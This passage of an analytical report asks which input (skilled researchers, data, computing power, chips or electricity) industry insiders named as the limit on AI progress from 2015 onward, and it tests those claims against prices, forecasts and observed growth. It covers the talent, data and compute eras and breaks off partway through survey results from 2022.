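# What the AI industry has said is holding AI back, 2015–2026, and how often it was right

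## What it means for one thing to hold AI back, and how to test the claim

Building and running an AI system takes skilled people, data, computing power, chips, electricity and money. Since about 2015, people who run, supply and finance AI companies have regularly named one of these as the limit on progress, and every few years they have settled on a different one. Anyone who forecasts AI has to judge whether these claims are right, because if a single item does limit progress, its supply is the most important thing to track.

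In January 2026 two chief executives named different bottlenecks a week apart. On January 15 C.C. Wei of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, told stock analysts that the large cloud companies said they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that now "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (TSMC, 2026). On January 22 Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, told an audience in Davos that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power". He added that "maybe even later this year" the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on (Fortune, 2026).

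The two claims cannot both be right for the whole industry at the same moment. If finished chips sit idle for lack of electricity, more chips from TSMC add nothing, and if powered buildings are waiting for chips, more electricity adds nothing. Both claims also came from people with an interest in the answer. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), the World Economic Forum's own account of the session, records that Musk offered solar power as the remedy and said that Tesla and SpaceX were each working toward large-scale solar manufacturing. The cloud companies that urged Wei to ignore everything except silicon were customers who wanted him to build more factories. Having an interest doesn't make a speaker wrong, but it is a reason to define terms before choosing a side.

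### Inputs, scarcity and the binding constraint

An input is anything that AI development uses up or depends on. Developers first train a model by feeding it very large amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. They then run the trained model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, and every answer takes more calculations. Both jobs run mostly on GPUs, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. Thousands of them are installed in data centers that need fast memory and a great deal of electricity. Researchers also use GPUs for experiments that test ideas before a full training run. Because the same chips can do all three jobs, a company short of them has to choose among serving customers, training its next model and running experiments.

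The binding constraint is the input that would speed progress if there were a little more of it, while more of the others would do little. Economists who study poor countries have used this idea for years, because a government that can carry out only one big reform wants to know which to choose. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that nobody can identify the binding constraint by looking at one input alone. A country with badly educated workers may still gain little from better schools if its firms lack the finance or electricity to employ the graduates.

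An input can be scarce without being the one that holds AI back. It is scarce when buyers cannot get as much as they want at the going price, and several inputs can be scarce together. In the default settings of a teaching calculator from a Stanford course, chip production grows 45% a year, network capacity 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%, while demand for computing grows 310%. All four supplies trail demand, so all four are scarce. But usable supply grows only as fast as the slowest input, so only energy limits growth, holding it to 15%.

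The calculator's makers call it a toy and concede that several inputs can each be a partial limit, that regions differ, and that training and inference run into different limits. Another weakness is that it compares growth rates and ignores starting levels, so an input growing slowly from a large surplus would show up as the bottleneck even though nobody was short of it. Wei's customers said they had roughly that kind of surplus in electricity.

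### Why the same shortage can matter a lot or a little

The calculator also assumes that developers must use the inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. They can often get the same result with less of one input and more of another, which economists call substitution. A shortage of one input holds developers back less when substitution is easier.

The standard way to express this is a production formula with one adjustable number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the formula to researchers and computing power in AI laboratories. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to researchers leads firms to use about 5% more computing per researcher. Firms can easily replace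 one input with the other when the elasticity is above 1, but mostly need both when it is below 1.

Suppose that output depends on two inputs, K and L, with equal weight, and that both start at 1, so that output is also 1. For an elasticity σ other than 1 or 0, the formula is

output = (½·K^r + ½·L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output is the square root of K times L, and doubling K raises it to √2, or 1.41. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/K + 1/L), and doubling K raises it to 1.33. At 0, the case of fixed proportions, output equals the smaller of the two inputs, so doubling K leaves output at 1.

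| How well the inputs substitute | Output if one input doubles | Output if it rises tenfold | Output if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (elasticity 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If chips doubled while electricity stayed fixed, an observer would have trouble telling the top two rows apart, because measurements of AI progress are too rough to distinguish 1.41 from 1.33 easily. The gap is clear after a tenfold rise, and in the second row output can never more than double, however much of the plentiful input is added.

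The example also shows how to measure whether an input is binding. When K has reached 10 and L is still 1, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1% more L raises output by 0.91%, while 1% more K raises it by only 0.09%, so L is clearly the binding constraint. At an elasticity of 1, 1% more of either input raises output by 0.5% whatever the quantities, so L isn't the binding constraint even though it is ten times scarcer than K. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* about all the inputs to AI, from researchers and data to computing power for experiments, training and inference. Whether any of them can become a bottleneck depends on how easily the inputs can replace one another.

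The elasticity has no agreed value. Using data on four AI laboratories, Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 with one version of their model and about zero with another.

How far one input can make up for a shortage of another also changes with time. In a finished data center, each chip needs a roughly fixed amount of electricity, but over two or three years the owner can install chips that do more calculations per watt. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the data centers that OpenAI rents grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a bit more than ninefold. Over the same period, OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common GPU of that period, to about 1.7 million. Better methods also save computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate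 that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. A shortage that severely limits AI this quarter may therefore limit it much less in three years, so a claim that was correct when made can mislead a forecaster who projects it forward.

### What a bottleneck claim can be about

A bottleneck claim is a public statement that one named input is the binding constraint on AI progress, or will be by a stated date. People often disagree about these claims because they are answering different questions.

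A constraint may limit a company's research progress, the size of its training runs or its ability to serve customers, and it can limit one without limiting the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. On those figures, OpenAI could have done a training run several times larger with the chips it had by giving up experiments. Claiming that it lacked the chips for a bigger model would therefore have been different from claiming that it lacked the chips to try its ideas, and a company may well choose which claim is true by how it divides its GPUs.

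Two claims can name the same input but differ in what it limits and when. Musk's claim about power concerned deployment, perhaps within the year. Epoch AI also named power, but as the constraint likely to limit the largest training runs of 2030 first, before chip manufacturing capacity does. It judged that runs of about 2×10²⁹ calculations would likely be possible by then, exceeding GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Power could run short for serving customers in 2026 while the largest run of 2030 goes ahead on schedule, or the reverse.

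Claims about what holds AI back can also confuse one firm with the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. Its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock roughly tripled, which was possible only because others held most of that stock. If two leading companies held 20% of the total and kept up that difference in growth, they would have about 80% within five years. Until then, a worldwide chip shortage need not slow the leaders if they can outbid everyone else, but smaller companies and universities would feel it much sooner. A report of no shortage from the head of a leading laboratory is therefore weak evidence about the industry, and a complaint from a small cloud company is weak evidence about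 the leaders. Claims can confuse one country with the whole industry in the same way. Fortune presented Musk's warning as one about the United States, on a problem that Chinese competitors do not have.

Wei and Musk were also describing different times. Wei was describing January 2026, when there was a gap that he expected to narrow over that year and the next, while Musk was predicting a surplus of unpowered chips. Their claims can be read as consistent, with chips short in January and power short by December. That reading is generous, since Musk also said in the present tense that power is the limit.

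Dates also matter because supply takes time to respond. Epoch AI puts the usual lead time for a very large GPU cluster at one to two years, though xAI completed its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days. Very large data centers take one to three years, and Meta's planned Hyperion site four to five. A claim about next year is therefore mostly about projects that companies have already started, which an insider may know a good deal about. A claim about five years out depends on investment that high prices might still attract.

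### Three tests

Santos and Hani list four signs that an input is binding: its price is high, output rises when the shortage eases, firms go to trouble to get around the shortage, and the firms that depend on the input most do worse than those that depend on it least. For public statements about AI, there is less data, but the speaker has often named a date, so this report asks three questions instead. Was the input scarce when the speaker named it? Did any dated forecast come true? Did the activity that the speaker said was being held back slow down?

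Shortages leave the clearest evidence, in prices, waiting times and quantities delivered for chips and electricity, and in salaries for people. The evidence of a GPU shortage in early 2026 was strong. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand rentals had sold out for every type of GPU, delivery of the newest chips stretched to June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents on older chips like the H100 to fall steeply. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from a busy market, but the combination of rising prices, delays and sold-out stock it reported is hard to explain without a real shortage.

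Prices alone can mislead. Cloud companies tend to keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods while the share of machines in use changes, so a price can stay flat even when there is nothing left to rent. Santos and Hani give a similar warning about electricity, where a subsidized tariff stays low even during power cuts. The type of price also matters. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that figure, which came from an index of actual transactions, with a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same chip. A price series is good evidence of scarcity when it follows one kind of contract over time, and better evidence when waiting times show the same pattern.

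The forecast test is simple, but it often cannot be applied because many bottleneck claims give no date. Someone who says "Silicon is a bottleneck" has predicted nothing about the future. Musk did give a period and an outcome, though he hedged with "maybe."

The slowdown test matters most to a forecaster, and it needs a measure that fits the claim. For training runs, that measure is training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). For research progress, the nearest measure is a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The index has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without that training at 6 points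 a year. For serving customers, one can look at sales. Epoch AI reports that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the same months in which SemiAnalysis found almost no GPUs to rent. Chips were plainly scarce, and the shortage may have limited Anthropic's sales, but it did not stop them from more than tripling.

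A claim can pass one test and fail another, and these mixed results are the informative ones. The discussion of each period from 2015 onward ends with a verdict on all three tests.

### What the tests cannot settle

This report collects prominent statements, made by well-known people and repeated by journalists. Executives who thought that everything was in slightly short supply, or that nothing was, did not make headlines. Some claims are famous because they came true and others because they failed badly, so it is hard to say whether the selection makes the industry look more or less accurate than it was. The share of these claims that came true is therefore a poor estimate of how often the industry as a whole is right.

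The first test is also rather easy to pass. In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman complained that the economists' method seldom gave development banks priorities, because almost any problem turns out to be a major constraint in some context. AI companies have been growing so fast that they have been short of most things most of the time. An insider who names an input at random has a fair chance of picking a scarce one, so scarcity alone earns a claim little credit.

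The slowdown test has the hardest limit to overcome, because nobody can observe the progress that a shortage prevented. Training compute grew fivefold a year, but it might have grown sevenfold with unlimited chips. A shortage can also push researchers toward more efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected, and when that happens, some of the recorded progress is due to the shortage. Comparing firms that had plenty of an input with firms that had little helps somewhat, but the firms with plenty usually also had more money and better-known researchers.

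## 2015–2019: skilled people and private data

In the second half of the 2010s, industry insiders who said something was limiting AI mostly pointed to a lack of skilled people or data. The AI boom of those years relied on deep learning, in which programmers train a large network of simple computing units on examples instead of writing rules, and few people knew how to do that well. Around the time Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, Yoshua Bengio, a researcher in the field at the University of Montreal, estimated in MIT Technology Review that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind.

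Andrew Ng, who then led about 1,200 people working on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, named data and skilled people as the scarce resources in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Harvard Business Review, 2016). Leading researchers published their ideas and often their code, he wrote, so a good team could copy a rival's software within a year or two. It could not easily get the rival's data, so Ng called data "the defensible barrier for many businesses". Companies also needed people to adapt free software to their own problems, and few people had the skill. He did not list computing power as scarce.

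Ng was talking about companies that wanted to use AI. At Stanford a few months later he called talent "the most scarce resource" and gave the same reason, and Lynch (2017) reported the remark as part of an answer to what was slowing adoption. Other insiders were talking about research. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019), a study for a Georgetown University research center, quotes Ian Goodfellow, who had been one of Google's top machine learning scientists, calling visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". An insurer that can't find a data scientist and a laboratory that can't get a visa for a leading researcher are short of different people, so evidence for one shortage is weak evidence for the other.

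### Who counted as an AI expert

The number that journalists and recruiters repeated most came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up co-founded by Bengio that built AI systems for other companies. In 2017 it estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the expertise to create machine learning systems. That December Tencent Research Institute, an arm of the Chinese internet company, and BOSS Zhipin published *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper that put the world's AI workforce at about 300,000 and demand at around a million or more.

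Element AI explained its method only in 2018, when it published new figures. Its first estimate had covered people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, a Bloomberg story carried by IndustryWeek. For the new count, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, mentioned terms such as "deep learning" or "computer vision", and listed relevant programming skills. It found 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. Including people who had earned their PhDs earlier raised the total about fourfold, to as many as 90,000.

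Tencent and BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment app, counted a much broader group of people. Their total of 300,000 consisted of about 100,000 people at universities and 200,000 in industry. More than 70,000 of the university group were master's and doctoral students who had not yet graduated, and only about 6,000 were established scholars. As examples of the industry group, the white paper gives 78,700 staff at 1,078 American AI start-ups and 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones. Those figures appear to cover all employees, which would include salespeople and accountants. Yet the same paper estimated that fewer than 1,000 people were able to lead the field.

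| Who counted, and when | Whom they included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2018 | People publishing and presenting at the forefront of research | about 5,000 |
| Element AI, 2017 | People active at AI conferences in the past seven years | fewer than 10,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | LinkedIn members with a PhD since 2015 and AI skills | 22,064 |
| Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | at most 90,000 |
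| Tencent and BOSS Zhipin, 2017 | Scholars, graduate students and people working in the AI industry | about 300,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | Anyone whose papers or online profiles showed AI skills | more than 720,000 |

The last row comes from Diffbot, a company that builds a searchable database of the web, and Axios reported its count in *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* (2018). Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that no single number could be correct, because the answer depends on the kind of AI work. They judged that Tencent and Diffbot had included people with only basic machine learning or software skills, while Element AI was looking for people who could contribute to cutting-edge research. Element AI's method also widened the gap by undercounting people in China, few of whom use LinkedIn.

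The demand figures are shakier than the headcounts. The white paper puts the shortfall in China alone at a million people or more, as a conservative estimate, but doesn't show the calculation. BOSS Zhipin's own recruitment data suggest a much milder shortage. Its index of supply against demand, where any value below 1 means a shortage, was 0.98 for 2017, close to balance. The index dropped to about 0.6 after the analysts removed the nearly 30% of applicants who fell far short of what employers wanted, and it was below 0.4 for specialists in speech and image recognition. Employers were short of qualified people, but an index of 0.6 is hard to reconcile with a shortfall some 25 times the combined workforce of all Chinese AI start-ups.

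Element AI and the other organizations that counted AI specialists all had something to sell. Bloomberg's reporter pointed out that customers who believe they can't hire AI specialists have more reason to buy from Element AI. Jean-François Gagné, the company's chief executive, answered that he wanted to push governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was holding back Element AI too. BOSS Zhipin, another of these organizations, makes its money from recruitment.

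### What pay and training showed

Pay is better evidence than any of these counts because employers actually spent the money. In 2017, a new PhD, or someone with less education and a few years' experience, could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, according to a New York Times report summarized by HR Dive. Leading researchers earned much more. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid one of them over $1.9 million in 2016 and spent more than $7 million of its $11 million budget that year on staff, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. DeepMind's wage bill rose from £105 million in 2016 to £400 million in 2018, partly because its staff grew, according to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018).

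Below the top researchers, the pay premium was modest. The median American respondent to a survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, earned $110,000. In China, the average pay that employers offered for AI jobs rose by nearly 8% a year between 2015 and 2017, about as fast as urban wages in general. A shortage of a million people should have pushed pay up faster. The pattern fits a severe shortage of a few thousand top researchers and an ordinary tight labor market for everyone else.

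Universities and employers could ease the second kind of shortage fairly quickly. American universities awarded nearly three times as many bachelor's degrees in computer science and engineering in 2017 as in 2009. In China, 36% more people moved into AI from other technical jobs in 2017 than in 2016, mostly programmers, and 30% of AI job advertisements asked for three years' experience or less. *AI Talent Report*, published by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025, says that fast-growing fields generally draw in capable people from other work. American universities awarded only 205 PhDs in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many of the computer science graduates could do the same job.

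Top researchers took longer to train. The number of computer science PhD students in the United States hardly changed between 2007 and 2017. But applications to Berkeley's doctoral program in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, when it admitted 38 students. Companies were also hiring away the professors who would have taught new researchers, and the share of deep learning papers with a corporate author rose from almost none in 2006 to about 40% in 2014.

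Even so, the research workforce grew. Element AI counted 22,400 people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, which VentureBeat (2019) reported as 36% more than in 2015 and 19% more than in 2017. Those percentages imply growth of about 7% a year from 2015 to 2017, before the jump in 2018. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* put the number who had done notably influential work at about 4,000. Over a similar period, Element AI (2019) found that the number of self-described AI specialists online rose by 66%, from 22,064 to 36,524. Anyone can add "deep learning" to a profile when the field pays well, so the 19% is probably closer to the real growth in researchers. Interest was rising faster than the number of published authors. The organizers of NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, up 41% in a year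 (infoDOCKET, 2019).

### Data as a barrier, and as a national advantage

Ng based his claim about data on supervised learning, the kind of AI that worked in 2016. It teaches a system to turn an input into an output by showing it many example pairs. A photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, each labeled by a person. A speech recognizer needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. A company that had collected such pairs could build a better product, attract more users and collect more pairs from them. Ng taught this loop to his students at Stanford, and argued that a company might eventually have enough data to keep competitors out.

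Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, disagreed. According to a 2018 summary on the blog The Waiter's Pad, he argued that ownership was "too narrow a concept" because data is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of it leaves as much for everyone else. The two views are less opposed than they sound, because data can be non-rival and still be locked in one company's servers, which was the barrier Ng described. That barrier limits competitors, not the company that holds the data, so Ng's argument gave no reason to expect the leaders in AI to slow down.

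Kai-Fu Lee applied the idea to countries. Lee had run Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, which invested in AI start-ups there and in the United States. In September 2018 he told a forum in China that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). People had been comparing data with oil for more than a decade. Lee's evidence was that Chinese companies in mobile payments, meal delivery and bicycle sharing had dozens of times as much data as their American counterparts.

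He also gave dates, which Ng had not, though his forecast changed with the audience. At the forum he expected China to be level with the United States in AI technology within five years. Ten days earlier he had said China would be in the lead within the same period, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). He told an audience in New York that China could pull ahead in business uses of AI in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. He conceded that the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports that he discounted that lead because academic research was open, so Chinese companies could use it too.

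Ng's and Lee's arguments both depended on research staying open, because data determines who leads only if everyone has the same methods. Research became less open once the leading laboratories stopped publishing how they built their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data.

### What 300 million images bought

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), a Google team led by Chen Sun measured how much a very large private dataset helped image systems. Researchers usually trained these systems first on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labeled pictures, and then adapted them to a specific task. The team compared a system trained on ImageNet with one trained on 300 million pictures from Google's internal collection, after adapting both to find and identify objects in photographs.

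On COCO, a standard public test of that task, the system trained on 300 million pictures scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the one trained on ImageNet. When the team trained on ImageNet first and the larger collection afterwards, the gain was 4.4 points. On a second public test, the gain was about 5 points with either method. These results were better than other researchers had recently obtained by doubling the number of layers in a network. They support Ng to some extent, since nobody outside Google had the pictures.

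The improvement was also small relative to the amount of data added. The team found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Going from 1.3 million to 300 million images is an increase of about 230 times, or a little over two tenfold steps, so each step was worth roughly 1.4 points on COCO. If the same rule held elsewhere, a country with thirty times as much data as its rival would be about 2 points ahead. The rule may not hold for payment records, though, and it only describes adding more data of the same kind. A company with no data of the right kind is much worse off than one with a tenth as much as its rival. The experiment is still a useful check on Lee's comparison of data to oil, because each barrel of oil yields as much energy as the one before it, while the 300 millionth picture improves a network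 far less than the first.

### Why the best models did without private data

The systems that came to lead the field did not need labelled data for their initial training. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the text itself supplies the correct answer and nobody has to label it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and GPT-3 in 2020 mostly on a public crawl of the web, with books and Wikipedia added. Any rival with enough money could have collected much the same text.

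For frontier developers, private data was not the barrier Ng described, because they replaced labeled private examples with a much larger amount of free public text and the computing power to process it. They have since bought private data too, to supplement the public text.

For companies that only want to use AI, Ng's argument has held up better. Blue River Technology, the example he gave at Stanford, mounts cameras on farm machines to recognize every plant in a field, and a web crawl would not contain those pictures. In 2022 he was still urging companies to become "data-centric" (Fortune, 2022). But language models have lowered the barrier for work with text, because a company that once needed thousands of examples can now describe the task to a general model in ordinary words.

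### The verdict on the three tests

Skilled researchers were scarce when insiders named them as a constraint, and their pay is the best evidence of it. The forecasts of a lasting shortage also came true. Gagné expected in 2018 that new university courses would take at least three to four years to ease the shortage, and Glassdoor's chief economist predicted around 2019 that demand would exceed supply for at least five more years. The pandemic reduced hiring in 2020, as Element AI (2020) acknowledged, but from 2015 to 2022 American job listings for AI software skills grew by an average of 31.7% a year, while the number of relevant bachelor's and master's degrees grew by about 8% a year and PhDs by 2.9%. Companies were still bidding up the pay of star researchers in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article in the newsletter of Ng's company. These forecasts were fairly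 safe, however, because they required only that a fast-growing field keep growing.

A lack of people did not visibly slow frontier research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, during the supposed talent shortage. Training an image-recognition system on a large dataset took three hours in October 2017 and 88 seconds in July 2019, according to Tech Brew (2019), although much of that gain came from using many more chips. The leading laboratories could outbid other employers, so the shortage fell mainly on universities and ordinary companies. In the 2017 white paper, Tencent's researchers had called people the decisive input, arguing that algorithms, computing power and data were largely taken care of. They were wrong about computing power, which insiders soon began to name as the constraint instead, but many AI researchers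 in a later survey by the Georgetown center still put people first.

The claims about data held up less well than those about skilled people. Labeled data was certainly hard to get, but no market price measures how hard, and Ng made no dated prediction. Lee's five-year forecast was wrong about frontier AI. More than a year after the five years ended, the Council of Economic Advisers still found the United States leading in top laboratories and frontier models. By then China was also producing more PhDs in AI-related fields. Lee's two-year forecast for business uses is harder to judge because he did not say how to measure who was ahead. A lack of private data did not slow the leading developers, who found a method that did not depend on it.

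The evidence on whether the two shortages slowed adoption is weaker. Companies that the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2018 ranked skill gaps among their top two barriers to adopting new technology, which agrees with Ng. But the survey recorded employers' opinions, and an employer who blamed a lack of skilled people may also have had no good use for them yet.

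## 2018–2022: computing power

Five months after Tencent's researchers described computing power as largely taken care of, OpenAI published figures suggesting the opposite. *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many calculations had gone into training 15 well-known systems since 2012. The number used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown somewhat more than tenfold a year. It rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself in 2017. If it had followed Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years, it would have risen sevenfold.

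OpenAI measured training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. For most systems, the researchers multiplied the operations needed per training example by the number of examples and passes through the data. Where a paper gave too little detail, they estimated the total from the number of GPUs and the days of training, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold increase.

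Better chips explained some of the growth in computing power, but most of it came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and said the growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

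The claims about skilled people described a shortage, but OpenAI did not report a shortage of computing power. It listed computing power as one of three drivers of AI, with algorithms and data, and chose to study it partly because it is the easiest to measure. It argued that more computing power reliably gave better results and that there was plenty left to buy. OpenAI had a stake in that argument. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

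Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) who worked at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, made the general argument in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He reviewed 70 years of AI research on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that made better use of ever cheaper computing then outperformed those programs. Togelius (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, a paper of advice for discouraged academics, summarizes this as the insight that simple methods which scale well always win once more computing is available.

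MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training a current model, which takes around 10²⁶ operations, on the hardware of different years. It would have cost about 70 million times today's world GDP on ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, and about $12 billion on the fastest supercomputer of 2012. In 2026 it costs about $105 million. The estimate assumes that the builders already had today's algorithms and data, so it shows that hardware alone would have stopped them. It doesn't show that hardware was the only obstacle, though the research group argues that better machines would also have brought the ideas and data sooner.

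### A formula for what computing buys

Sutton's essay gave no numbers. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University supplied them in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the piece that actually comes next. Kaplan's team found that it falls smoothly as training compute rises:

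L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, which the team estimated at about 3.3×10⁸ petaflop/s-days. The formula applies when developers divide the compute sensibly between training a larger model and training on more text.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. For that amount, the formula gives a loss of 1.77, which means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 17%. A tenth of the compute gives a loss of 1.99 and a probability of about 14%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

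That looks like a poor return, much like the one Google's team got from 300 million images, but it was predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it. Small cuts in loss also came with skills that developers had not trained for, such as GPT-3's ability to write passable code. The weakest part of the work was its advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that developers should train on far more text than Kaplan's team had recommended, which raised the question of whether enough text existed.

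### The forecast that the trend would become unaffordable

Others soon asked whether growth at the rate OpenAI had reported could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called it "astoundingly fast" two months after OpenAI's analysis came out. The most detailed argument that it could not last came in January 2022 from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

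In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of the growth in computing power that OpenAI had described, using the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train, and more likely about $4.6 million. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

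Cheaper computing would delay the date only slightly. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, which is faster than the recent record, the cost of training would pass American GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. With computing use doubling every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in the starting price would move the date by less than a year. Price assumptions therefore made little difference to the forecast if the trend continued, so the forecast was a strong argument that the trend would not continue.

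Besides money, the supply of chips and the communication between them were also obstacles. On the same trend, one model would need every data center GPU in the world for three years by the end of 2025. Chips training the same model also have to exchange results, and CSET's *AI and Compute* treats the resulting congestion as arguably the main impediment to larger models. It also found early signs of a slowdown. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI's trend line had implied for a training run by the time it came out, which was about 20,000 petaflop/s-days.

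Lohn and Musser also concluded from this, less directly, that progress would depend much more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on large increases in computing, so they advised the American government to put skilled people first. Yet their own figures showed how much algorithms would have to make up. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000.

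### Asking researchers what limited them

In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed American AI researchers about the same question. It compiled 27,172 email addresses of people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 addresses of people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. CSET's 2023 report counts only the complete responses and gives the total as more than 400 researchers, while *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) includes the partial ones and gives it as more than 500. Another 47 people answered through personal networks, and including them did not change the main results, according to *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public code archive.

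Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities, 29% in industry and 3% in government. The 533 responses amount to under 2% of the addresses on the two lists, so the respondents may not be typical.

On four questions about their own work, respondents put people ahead of computing, though less clearly on the last one:

- Thinking of their most significant project of the past five years, 90% called specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to its success. For large amounts of computing the figure was 52%, and for unique data 51%.
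- If their current budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy computing, and a similar share would spend on data.
- Over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of computing.
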